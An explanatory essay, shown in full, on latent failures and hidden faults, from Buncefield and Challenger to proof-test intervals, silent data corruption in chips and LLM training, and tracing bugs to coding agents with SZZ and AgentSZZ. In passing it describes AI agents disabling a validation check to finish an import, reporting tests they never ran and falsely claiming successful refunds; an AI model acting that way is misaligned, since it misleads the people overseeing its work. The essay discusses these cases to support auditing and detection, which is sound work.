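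In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner compared three public inquiries into British disasters and found that the institutions involved had rigid beliefs, attended to decoy problems and neglected complaints from outside. His 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*, described such problems as building up over an incubation period, according to the essay *Disaster Incubation*. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Brazilian teaching slides from UNESP on the book's 1997 edition, gives his definition of a disaster, which includes the collapse of precautions that people had until then accepted as adequate. So during the incubation period, most people think the precautions work.

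Complaints about an agent can be decoys if they draw a team's attention away from failures that nobody reports. The institutions Turner studied neglected complaints they had received, but a team receives no complaints about these failures.

### The padlock at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north-west of London. The tank had two protections against overfilling. A gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room and set off alarms as the level rose. An independent switch higher up was supposed to close the valves and sound a final alarm.

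The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' report on the causes, describes how the gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. at a reading below all its alarm levels. The control room supervisor relied on the alarms, so he had no reason to act. The switch also failed. By 5:37 petrol was running out of the roof vents, and just after six the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days.

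Contractors had fitted the switch on 1 July 2004. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the manufacturer hadn't explained this. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After the periodic tests, the lever either stayed in the inoperable position or could fall into it. The switch may therefore have been useless for up to 17 months, partly because of the tests that should have exposed the problem. The fault stayed hidden in normal use because the switch only had to work if the tank was overfilled.

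Some of the problems were visible. The gauge had stuck intermittently since August, and neither the managers nor the maintenance contractors dealt with the cause. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, staff distrusted the gauges and suspected that the switches wouldn't stop the flow, so they had started setting an alarm clock for when a tank should be nearly full. They could do this only for the one pipeline over which they had some control. The European Commission's research centre, JRC, adds that the gauge system could raise an alarm if the movement it measured in a tank differed from what the operator expected. Nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

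### Why layers of defence hide errors

The usual terms for such accidents come from the psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, errors with an immediate bad effect, from latent failures, decisions or actions that cause damage only when they later combine with a local trigger. At Buncefield, the missing padlock was the latent failure and the stuck gauge was the trigger. Reason compared latent failures to pathogens that stay in the body without causing disease until something else, such as stress, sets them off. Operators commit most active failures, while latent ones come mainly from people far from the accident in time and place, such as designers, managers and maintenance staff.

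Reason's main evidence was an analysis of 387 root causes behind 180 incidents at nuclear plants, of which operators had initiated only about 8%. This figure seems to come from multiplying the share of causes that were human performance problems (52%) by the share of those in which somebody failed to follow procedures (16%). If so, the figure is partly a matter of definition, because it attributes every cause filed under "lack of knowledge or training" to the organization.

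In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, a paper from the late 1980s, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such errors last. Engineers protect hazardous plants with several defences in a row, so that no single fault can cause an accident. But a single fault then has no visible effect, and the person who made the error gets no sign of it. Rasmussen contrasts this with driving through Paris at rush hour, which people survive because they see their mistakes immediately and correct them.

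Software has defences like this too. Suppose a coding agent is importing customer addresses for the shop, and the import keeps stopping at a check that rejects malformed ones. The agent switches off the check and the import finishes. The developer sees a completed task and no sign of a problem until a courier returns a batch of parcels. Reason found that operators in several disasters had likewise disabled a defence because it got in the way of a goal that seemed sensible at the time.

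Rasmussen concluded that shortening the time latent errors last would do more for safety than making them rarer. If each error does harm at a constant rate until someone finds it, halving the number of errors reduces harm as much as halving their duration, so the advantage of shortening them is presumably practical. Regular inspection can cut a fault's duration from a year to a week, but nobody knows how to make people, or agents, err fifty times less often.

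Rasmussen also argued that smooth production is necessary for safety but not sufficient, criticising a claim then common in the nuclear industry that it is a good indicator of safety. Cursor's makers used a similar indicator when they counted a user moving on to the next feature as a sign of success. Checks that look beyond such indicators are hard to fund, because a risk programme that works has no visible results and, in Rasmussen's view, is among the first things an organization cuts under economic pressure.

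### Damage that people have seen and accepted

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket's rubber O-ring seals. Engineers at the booster's manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F that morning. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls that she expected to find managers breaking rules, but found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. Engineers couldn't observe the O-rings in flight, so they examined them after the shuttle returned, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, for example with a heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to treat the problem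 as an acceptable risk.

Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). In a passage reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers together developed a definition of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". In 2003, a piece of foam damaged the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on re-entry. The accident board's findings resembled those on Challenger.

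NASA had already detected the damage, so better detection would not have solved this problem. Staff at Buncefield had also come to accept a sticking gauge. A similar problem can arise with agents. A team that knows its agent sometimes reports tests it never ran may start by running those tests itself every time. After six months in which the tests mostly pass, it may treat the false reports as a quirk and stop checking.

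### The trouble with hindsight

Latent causes are much easier to find after an accident has shown where to look. In 1990 Reason wrote that his metaphor of latent failures as pathogens would be worthless if investigators could identify those failures only in retrospect. By 1997 he thought that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) quotes this remark and a later complaint by Young and colleagues that investigations could turn into a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was an ordinary human error.

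Reason also changed the term from latent failure to latent condition. His collaborator John Wreathall had pointed out that a decision can leave a weakness in a system without being an error. The new term is fairer to managers, but it makes the idea even broader, since nearly any budget, shift pattern or design choice can count as a latent condition after an accident.

Cook (1998) argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a catastrophe needs several failures together. Investigators who look for several failures after a catastrophe can therefore expect to find them. Knowing the outcome also makes the earlier events seem more obvious to them than they were. Rasmussen pointed out that a violation can look unacceptable afterwards even though it was reasonable, or even necessary, at the time.

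He also noticed that people stop looking for causes once the explanation satisfies their audience. People who live in wooden houses with open wiring will accept "the short-circuit caused the fire" as complete, but people who live in brick houses will ask why the fuse didn't blow and what was burning.

Suppose there are 100 depots, each with 20 defects about as serious as a missing padlock, and one depot explodes because two of its defects coincide. The investigators will report those two. But the other 1,998 did no harm, and an inspector who had warned about all 2,000 beforehand would have been right one time in a thousand. Investigators also have to examine the depots that didn't explode to learn which defects matter.

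Other critics object to the picture that made Reason famous. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a paper for doctors, gives the simplified version, in which defences are slices of Swiss cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel find this too static and linear, and Nancy Leveson objects that it assumes the barriers are independent. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that these critics ignore Reason's more detailed versions, and that a simple picture is valuable because engineers, managers and regulators can all use it. That is a fair defence of the picture as a teaching aid. Reason himself conceded that no experiment could refute the model.

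### Half the test interval

For a single device with a known job, engineers can avoid most of these arguments. They test it on a schedule and calculate how much of the time it will be broken without anyone knowing. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the device develops dangerous faults that nobody notices, and $T$ the interval between tests. If $\lambda T$ is small, it is roughly the probability of a fault during one interval. The fault is equally likely to start at any moment, so on average it lasts for half the interval before the next test finds it. The share of time the device is out of action is then

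$$\lambda T \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

The formula comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, where this share is called the average probability of failure on demand. With one fault per 10,000 hours and a test every 720 hours (about a month), it is 3.6%, so the device would fail to respond to about one in 28 emergencies that came at random moments. Testing every week would reduce this to 0.84%.

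The calculation in Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, assumes that the fault rate is constant and that each test leaves the device as good as new. The second assumption failed at Buncefield, where staff could finish a test and leave the switch disabled.

A test also has to be able to reveal the fault. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, shows this with illustrative numbers for a valve that must close in an emergency. The plant shuts down every four years for a full test. Between shutdowns, staff can move the valve part of the way every three months.

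| Fault | Rate per year | Does the quarterly test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve doesn't close fully | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown | 0.006 | No |

With only the full test, the valve is out of action 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 3.2% of the time. Adding the quarterly test reduces this to 1.5%. Running that test every hour would reduce it only to 1.4%, because the failures in the last two rows could still go undetected for up to four years.

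### What aviation requires

The US aviation regulator defines a latent failure as one that neither the crew nor the aircraft's systems detect or announce when it occurs. Until recently, its rules did not stop manufacturers from certifying aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Inspecting for the most serious latent failures was industry practice, but the rules did not require it.

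The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed both. Manufacturers must now eliminate a significant latent failure where practical, and otherwise minimise the time it can last. There is an exception if the aircraft would still meet the main safety limits with the failure already present. A stricter set of conditions applies where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show three things:

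- Adding another backup is impractical.
- With one latent failure already present, the remaining failures that would complete the catastrophe are "remote", meaning that they might happen several times in the life of a whole fleet but aren't expected on each aircraft.
- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to at most 1 in 1,000.

Any inspections needed to meet these limits become mandatory maintenance. Europe's regulator had adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

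The device tested monthly has a 3.6% average, which is 36 times the limit of 1 in 1,000. If we read the limit as an average over the interval between tests, staff would have to test that device every 20 hours to meet it.

### Auditing an agent's work

Errors in an agent's work also build up between checks, but an audit of documents or code usually misses some of them. Suppose audits take place at intervals of $T$, and each one catches a fraction $c$ of the errors still hidden. An error waits $T/2$ on average for its first audit. It takes $1/c$ audits on average to catch it, and every audit after the first adds another $T$. The mean delay is

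$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{c} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Monthly audits that catch half the hidden errors therefore leave an error in place for 45 days on average.

| Share of hidden errors each audit catches | Mean delay, audits every 30 days | Mean delay, audits every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 days | 3.5 days |
| 50% | 45 days | 10.5 days |
| 20% | 135 days | 31.5 days |
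| 10% | 285 days | 66.5 days |

Weekly audits that each catch 20% of the hidden errors find more of them over a month than a single monthly audit that catches half, provided that each audit has an independent chance of catching every error that earlier audits missed. This favours frequent, less thorough checks over rare, thorough ones.

That condition is easy to break. If a firm rechecks a random tenth of its agent's reports and draws each sample from all the reports to date, its $c$ is 10%. If it draws only from the latest month, a wrong report left out of that month's sample is never rechecked, and 90% of the wrong reports stay hidden for good.

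An audit can also have a blind spot, like the quarterly valve test. Suppose half of the agent's errors are false refunds, which auditors always catch by checking the ledger, and half are faults in code that the auditors never read. The auditors catch half of the errors in the first month, so $c$ appears to be 50% and the formula gives an average duration of 45 days. But the false refunds last 15 days on average, and the audits never find the code faults. A second audit of the same work would reveal the blind spot, because auditors with a true $c$ of 50% would find half of the remaining errors, while these auditors would find none.

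### Where the analogy fails

Several of the engineers' assumptions don't hold for agents. One is that components fail independently, which is doubtful even for hardware. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of three sensors that protect a plant as long as two work. If 10% of sensor faults affect all three at once, those shared faults account for about 87% of the time the protection is down.

When an agent writes code, the tests for it and a review of both, probably far more than 10% of its faults are shared across the three. The `to_cents` function and its three passing tests, for example, share a fault. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If they err independently, 1% of errors get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from shared blind spots, about 5% do.

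Shared causes can also make failures easier to trace and fix. Reason distinguished general types of failure from the individual tokens they produce, and argued that fixing a type can remove a large class of tokens. If one broken payment tool caused all 50 of the shop's false refunds, an auditor who finds one can trace the other 49, which makes $c$ much higher than the sampling rate alone would give.

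The fault rate doesn't stay constant either. Valves age fairly predictably, but a software provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight. In AlShikh's test of business requests, two Claude models silently altered far more of the instructions than the other 13 models did. A company that measured $\lambda$ in spring may therefore know little about its agent in autumn. And if audits find errors after a mean delay of 45 days, many of the errors they find after a switch will come from the old model.

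*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a paper on software in safety systems, notes that the IEC measure is designed mainly for hardware, with its tests and repair times. For software that acts on demand, the paper instead considers a fixed probability of failure at each demand. This fits a refund agent better, since the agent doesn't break at some moment and stay broken until a test. But that probability is supposed to stay the same over the product's life, so changing the model undermines it too.

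Finally, a test schedule needs a list of faults to test for. Even in HSE's valve example, the largest entry is for unknown faults, at 0.006 of the 0.016 a year. Engineers can in principle estimate that rate from the records of many identical valves, including those that failed for reasons nobody had thought of. An agent running on a model released last month has no such record. An auditor who compares its refunds with the ledger every week will not notice a softened contract clause until somebody thinks to check for one. The same is true of a cent missing from each $19.99 refund, if the ledger contains the same wrong amount.

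## What does silent data corruption in computers teach?

Computers sometimes fail in much the same way as the refund agent. In silent data corruption, a processor or disk produces a wrong value without raising an error, and the program continues with that value. Data-centre operators have been finding and counting these faults since about 2016, and their records are far better than any that exist for agent failures.

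Programmers mostly assume that a broken computer stops instead of continuing with wrong results. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Govindaraju and other engineers at Google, calls this assumption "fail-stop". According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, the chips that break this assumption left the factory with a defect, developed one with age, or differ slightly from others in their timing.

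Corruption is easier to detect in stored data than in calculations. When a system stores a file, it can also store a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, and recalculate it when it reads the file back. If the two numbers differ, something has changed. A new calculation has no known answer to compare its result with.

### The files that disappeared

Meta's engineers described the best-known case in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), and *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) on DSHR's Blog reproduces much of their account. A job calculated each file's size, skipped any file of size zero, and decompressed the rest and wrote them to a database. On one machine, the size calculation sometimes returned 0 for files that had contents. The job skipped those files and finished normally.

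The loss showed up in other software, when an application that kept a list of the compressed files tried to retrieve some that were missing. Every step after the bad calculation had worked correctly, since empty files should be skipped.

The fault appeared only when the job ran on that machine. Several engineering teams had to log every step on every machine to find the one responsible, because its own system logs showed no errors. When they ran the job as a single thread, the error became consistent. Core 59 of the processor (a modern chip has many cores, each able to run programs separately) gave 0 for the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$, which should be 156. It gave the correct answer, 142, for $1.1^{52}$. The engineers then had to cut the program that reproduced the fault from 430,000 lines to 60 to see which instructions were involved.

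Google's engineers found a core that encrypted data wrongly and made the matching mistake when decrypting it. Encrypting and decrypting a message on that core returned the original message, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish. The shop's coding agent also made matching mistakes when it wrote both `to_cents` and the tests for it.

A faulty processor can also raise false alarms. At Alibaba, a processor that miscalculated checksums led a service to report 26 cases of invalid data in about four and a half hours, although the data was fine.

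### How common faulty processors are

In 2021, Meta and Google were vague about how often silent data corruption occurs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first precise figure, based on testing more than a million of Alibaba's processors over 32 months with 633 test programs. It counted only faults that the processors' manufacturer had confirmed. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) then reported on Google's own chips, including AI accelerators.

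| Operator | How it found them | Faulty processors |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | Production incidents and tests | A few cores per several thousand machines |
| Meta, 2022 | Repeated tests across the fleet | About 1,000 per million |
| Alibaba, 2023 | Tests before and during service | 361 per million |
| Google, 2025 | Extended tests on some of the chips it had replaced | About 1,000 per million |

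Google's 2025 figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million chips across 11 hardware platforms, and Mitra and colleagues call these lower bounds because the tests aren't thorough. They estimate 5,000 per million when they count every defect that factory tests missed, including those that only cause crashes, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500.

The operators found the faults at very different stages. Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they entered service. On one Google platform, a few days of testing after installation found only 12% of the defective machines, and Google found the rest later.

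| How Google found the machine | Share |
|---|---|
| Tests before it took on any work | 12% |
| Tests during its working life | 29% |
| Crashes and other health signals | 49% |
| Checks built into important services | 10% |

The two figures cover different things. Google's includes machines that only crash and leaves out tests before installation. How each company found faults probably matters too. Alibaba's rate counts processors that failed its tests, so it misses any that corrupt data but pass every test. Wang and colleagues did find such faults after long debugging. Google also counted machines it found in other ways, and these made up 59% of its total.

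Several times, Google's tests found fewer and fewer bad chips, which suggested that few were left, but then different tests found many more. A falling count of discoveries can mean that the tests have run out of faults they can detect.

A defective chip doesn't err constantly. The median faulty processor at Google gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,220 hours (about 51 days). Suppose an operator has a million processors, 1,000 of them faulty, and each errs at that median rate. Then

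$$1{,}000 \times 24 \times \frac{820{,}000}{10^9} \approx 20$$

wrong outputs occur every day somewhere in the fleet. The true average is probably higher than this, because some chips err far more often than the median. When Wang and colleagues took faulty processors and ran only the tests that each was known to fail, about half of the combinations produced more than one error a minute.

### Corruption in AI training

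Training a large AI model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so at least one of them is likely to be faulty. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, Meta had six interruptions that it attributed to silent corruption. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulates faults in a data-centre chip, puts Meta's six cases at 1.4% of its unexpected interruptions.

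These counts include only corruption that somebody noticed. Google's median for faulty AI accelerators is one wrong output per 1,092 hours. At that rate, if one chip in 1,000 were faulty, a job on 16,000 chips would have about 19 wrong outputs in 54 days. Meta's count of six is lower, perhaps because Meta removes bad chips early or uses a different kind of chip. Some wrong outputs may also have gone into the model without interrupting the job.

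Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tested how silent corruption affects training. A cloud provider lent them 15 machines it had withdrawn for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, with every instruction in the same order, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

Developers usually monitor training by tracking the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss was practically identical on the faulty machines and the healthy one, although the models' internal values were drifting apart. One machine's calculations were consistently wrong, but the errors never showed up in the loss.

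Most of this corruption did no measurable harm. The team also further trained an existing model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The versions trained on faulty machines usually scored about as well as the healthy version, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model got 0% of the test questions right, compared with 90.8% for the healthy version. The loss also jumped on two other machines during that task, but those runs recovered because the jumps came earlier.

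Their experiments used one machine at a time. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from the Chinese technology company ByteDance that in a large job, one corrupted gradient (the correction a chip calculates for the model) can contaminate the update that all the machines share. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that small disturbances can accumulate because training continues from the corrupted state.

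Researchers know much less about inference, when a trained model answers users. Most studies of it inject artificial faults, which may not resemble those in real chips. One wrong number inside the model might change a word or nothing at all, and a user could hardly tell a slightly worse answer caused by a bad chip from one the model would have given anyway.

### What the defences cost and what they miss

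Checksums protect data in transit. Wang and colleagues point out that if the processor gets a result wrong before it calculates the checksum, the checksum matches the wrong result. Some checksum methods also rely heavily on vector instructions, which process many numbers at once and are among the processor features that fail most often.

Another approach is to do the calculation twice and compare the results. Building duplicate circuits into a chip more than doubles the area and energy needed for the parts it covers, which is too much for ordinary computing. Running the same instructions twice on one core catches more errors than one might expect, because the chip's internal state differs each time, but it wouldn't have caught Google's faulty encryption core.

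Some results are much cheaper to check than to produce. Multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices) is most of the work in training a model. Take a small case:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying those totals by the second matrix gives $4\times5+6\times7=62$ and $4\times6+6\times8=72$, which match the column totals of the answer, as they must if the answer is correct. If a faulty chip wrote 42 instead of 43, the first column of the answer would add up to 61 instead of 62. For $n \times n$ matrices, the check takes roughly $n^2$ steps and ordinary multiplication takes roughly $n^3$.

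This check didn't reliably detect corruption when Ma and colleagues tried it on their faulty machines, probably because computers round decimal fractions, so the totals never match exactly and the check has to tolerate small differences. The errors are often small too. At Alibaba, 99.9% of the errors in one common number format changed the value by less than 0.02%. The team instead recommends having a spare machine repeat the work of one other machine at a time and compare the results.

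Meta relies on tests with known answers to detect silent data corruption. In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of test on one family of processor defects. Fleetscanner tests a machine for minutes while it is out of service for maintenance, about once every 180 days according to Meta (2022). Ripple runs tests that last a fraction of a second alongside the machine's normal work.

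| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 68 million in about 3 years | 2.5 billion a month |
| Machine time for testing | 4 billion seconds in about 3 years | 100 million seconds a month |
| Share of detected faults it can find | 93% | 77% |
| Found only by this method | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Fleetscanner's total testing time works out to about 110 million seconds a month, so Ripple is faster with roughly the same amount of testing. Ripple splits its testing time into many more, much shorter tests. It also finds some faults that long tests can't, because those faults appear when a core switches between different kinds of work.

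Dixit and colleagues could count only the faults that at least one of the two methods found, so the methods' shares add up to 100%. The 93% is a share of known faults, and Fleetscanner's real recall is lower if both methods missed some.

Tests also miss faults that appear only under certain conditions. One Alibaba processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, and days of testing below that temperature found nothing. Another failed a test only after a different test had heated the chip. Close checking can itself hide a fault. When Ma and colleagues compared every intermediate result on one machine, the comparisons slowed it down and errors became very rare, but with lighter checks the same machine was wrong at every step. A device that passes a test can also fail it later. Meta ran an identical calculation on one device every day, and the failures began after six months.

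Testing can take much less time if operators know which tests are likely to find faults. In one large group of Alibaba's machines, 560 of the 633 test programs had never found a fault. Wang and colleagues gave more time to the tests that had found faults, and limited the chips' temperature. A round of tests then took 1.02 hours instead of 10.55 and found more of the known errors, though they tried this on only six faulty processors. A schedule that favours past successes is also weaker against a new kind of fault. *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, a later article by Wang and Zhang, still describes existing defences as inefficient, partly because their assumptions don't match what happens in practice.

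Google uses crashes to find processor cores that corrupt data. If at least 80% of a machine's recent operating-system crashes occur on one core and come from several parts of the system's code, the cause is probably the core and not a software bug. More than 70% of the cores this rule identified turned out to corrupt data, and fewer than 10% were false alarms.

Checking only a sample of the work takes less computation than checking all of it, and it can still expose a defective chip because the chip will err again. Mitra and colleagues suggest this for "eventual detection", accepting that some wrong results will get through first. Their figures show that detection could be slow. If a faulty AI chip gives one wrong output in 1,092 hours and the operator checks 1% of its work, the first detection takes about 12 years on average.

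### What carries over to agents

Sampling should work far better for agents because they fail much more often. A random 100 conversations from Advani's airline and retail tests would contain about ten false claims of success. But agents' results are harder to judge. A processor test can compare millions of answers a second with known results, such as $1.1^{53}$ = 156.24. A lawyer may need an hour to decide whether an agent has summarised a contract correctly, and two lawyers may disagree.

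Redundancy is also less useful for checking agents than for checking processors. The healthy machines in the training experiments gave exactly the same output for the same calculation, so any difference meant a fault. Two competent agents drafting the same letter will write different versions, so a difference between them isn't evidence of a mistake. If both agents run on the same model, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Agreement between two separate processors is much stronger evidence, because only about one processor in 1,000 is faulty.

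Operators can also take a bad machine out of service and leave the others running. Withdrawing one copy of an agent would not help if its weakness is in the model, because every copy would have it.

Chip faults, like agent failures, can be hard to reproduce. A defective chip fails again, but sometimes only at a certain temperature or with certain numbers. Google sent selected defective chips back to their manufacturers, who couldn't reproduce any fault in 36% of them. An agent may also handle the same request correctly the second time, so whoever reruns a failed job to investigate it may find nothing wrong.

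Checks that take little computation can also be used wherever part of an agent's work has an exact answer. In the kettle shop, a check much like the matrix one would compare the agent's refunds with the ledger. If the agent says it has issued 1,000 refunds of $48, or $48,000, and the ledger shows $45,600, the $2,400 difference reveals that 50 refunds are missing without anyone reading a chat. Like a checksum computed on a wrong result, this check would miss a wrong amount that appeared in both the agent's report and the ledger. Checksums could also protect the parts of a document that an agent had no reason to change. If it was asked to correct one row of a spreadsheet, a program could confirm that every other row is unchanged. This would catch some of the damage that DELEGATE-52 measured, though someone would still have to read the corrected row.

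Google's crash rule may be the most useful idea to borrow. It works because a defective core fails visibly as well as silently, so the visible failures show where to look for the silent ones. If the shop's payment tool sometimes returns an error and sometimes returns "ok" without making a refund, the errors the agent reports are a reason to check the tool's "ok" responses too. The `to_cents` function never signals an error, so the rule would not help find its failures.

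## How can a bug or outage be traced back to an agent?

Suppose the shop's accountant notices that refunds on the $19.99 toaster are a cent short, and a developer fixes the bug in `to_cents`. The shop then wants to know whether its coding agent wrote the faulty line. If it did, someone should check the agent's other code for handling money, and any comparison between the agent and the shop's own developers should include the bug.

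Tracing a bug to an agent means going from the symptom, such as short refunds, to the fix, then to the commit that introduced the bug, and finally to that commit's author. A commit is a saved change to a program's code, which a version-control system, usually Git, stores with a date, a message and an author's name. This method works only after somebody has noticed the symptom and fixed the cause, so it can't trace bugs that remain unnoticed or unfixed.

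### From the fix to the bug-introducing commit

Software researchers usually trace a bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug with SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Here is a short history of the shop's function.

| Date | Author | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March | Agent | Writes `to_cents`, with the line `return int(dollars * 100)` |
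| April | Developer | Adds a comment above that line |
| October | Developer | Replaces `int` with `round` and rewords the comment |

SZZ works backward from the October commit.

1. Find the fix. In large studies, a program searches commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix".
2. List the existing lines that the fix changed or deleted. Here these are the `return` line and the comment.
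3. Look up who last touched each of them before the fix, using a Git command called `git blame`. The `return` line leads to the March commit and the comment to the April one.
4. Filter the candidates. A comment can't make a refund wrong, so April drops out and March remains. The agent wrote the bug.

*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many variants, which differ mostly in the last step. One ignores comments and blank lines, and another ignores merges, which combine two lines of work without changing what the program does. A third recognises refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does), but only in Java.

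Refactoring can hide a bug's origin. If a developer had renamed `dollars` to `price` in May, `git blame` would show her harmless commit for the faulty line instead of the one that introduced the bug.

SZZ has a worse problem with bugs that consist of missing code. Suppose the agent wrote the shop's refund routine like this:

```python
response = payments.refund(order, amount)
reply("Your refund is on its way.")
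```

The routine never checks whether the payment service returned a refund number. The repair adds two lines and changes no existing ones, so SZZ has no old line to look up. Researchers call such a repair a ghost commit. Of the 1,500 Linux kernel fixes that Lyu and colleagues used as a test, 17.5% were ghost commits. In another 13.9%, the bug came from a commit that touched none of the files in the fix.

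Many projects also squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it. Looking up the history of a line then leads to one large commit that may combine an agent's work with a developer's corrections and may no longer name the agent.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) uses a common ready-made version of SZZ. The paper reports that in an earlier test against developers' own records, this version had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67, so about six in ten of the commits it identified had not introduced a bug, and it missed a third of those that had.

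### What AgentSZZ adds

Lyu and colleagues gave the search to AgentSZZ, an AI agent that runs on GPT-5-mini. Like its predecessors, it starts with `git blame`. It can then inspect whole commits, search the project's history for a phrase, follow one function through its past versions, or search all the code as it stood at an earlier date. It can take at most 15 steps. The researchers instruct it to look past refactoring and to check whether the bug would exist without each candidate commit.

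For one Linux bug, for example, the fix changed a storage device driver, and `git blame` led to a commit that had replaced indirect calls with direct ones. The agent read that commit and recognised it as a mechanical rewrite. It then searched the rest of the code for the function involved, found it in a shared library, and traced it through an older name to a 2017 commit that had rewritten how the library handled events. That commit, which was four years older than the fix and in a different file, had introduced the bug.

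The table compares AgentSZZ with the basic algorithm and LLM4SZZ, the best earlier method. LLM4SZZ uses a language model to assess the candidates from `git blame` in a fixed procedure.

| | Precision, Linux | Recall, Linux | Precision, Apache projects | Recall, Apache projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 45% | 58% | 25% | 44% |
| LLM4SZZ | 63% | 55% | 61% | 40% |
| AgentSZZ | 79% | 71% | 72% | 45% |

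On Linux, the hard cases account for up to about half of AgentSZZ's gain in recall over LLM4SZZ. AgentSZZ found the origin of 64% of the ghost commits, compared with 40% for LLM4SZZ, and 43% of the bugs that started in another file, compared with 16%. It takes about 39 seconds and costs about a cent per fix. Its recall is low on the Apache projects partly because bugs there often have more than one origin and AgentSZZ tends to name only one.

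Tracing a bug to the commit that caused it may work less well in a private codebase than in Linux. When Lyu and colleagues took away all the tools and left only the text of the fix, the model still found about an eighth of the commits that caused the Linux bugs, but none of those in the Apache projects, probably because it had seen the kernel's history in training.

The researchers also read 50 of AgentSZZ's mistakes. In 35 of them, it chose a plausible commit near the true one, or a later commit in the same line of work. It rated its confidence as high in 40 of the 50, so the rating does little to help a manager decide which traces to trust. Some of these mistakes are harmless for the shop's purposes, though, because the wrong commit still leads to the right author if the agent wrote the whole file.

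AgentSZZ treats only the commit with the faulty logic as introducing a bug, even if a later commit exposed it. Suppose a developer wrote `to_cents` years ago, when every price in the shop was a whole number of dollars, and the agent later added the $19.99 toaster. Under this rule, the developer introduced the bug. A manager might reasonably object that the function worked until the agent used it for something new.

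*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used an agent to find the commits that introduced known security flaws. It describes automatic attribution as unreliable and says that agent-based tracing reduces the problem without eliminating it.

### Who wrote the commit?

The last step, tracing a commit to its author, depends on provenance, the recorded evidence of which person, tool or agent made a change. Git copies the author's name from the settings of the computer that makes the commit, and anyone can change those settings. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence, because it proves that the holder of a particular key signed the commit and nobody has altered it since. But an agent on a developer's computer may sign with her key, so a valid signature doesn't show whether she or the agent wrote the code.

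Researchers look for marks that coding agents leave behind. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for four kinds of these marks.

| Trace | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent commits under its own account | OpenHands |
| The commit message names the agent, for example as co-author | Claude Code, Replit |
| The developer's name carries a tag such as "(aider)" | Aider |
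| Almost no commits carry a mark, but the project contains a settings file for the tool | GitHub Copilot's editor tools, Cursor |

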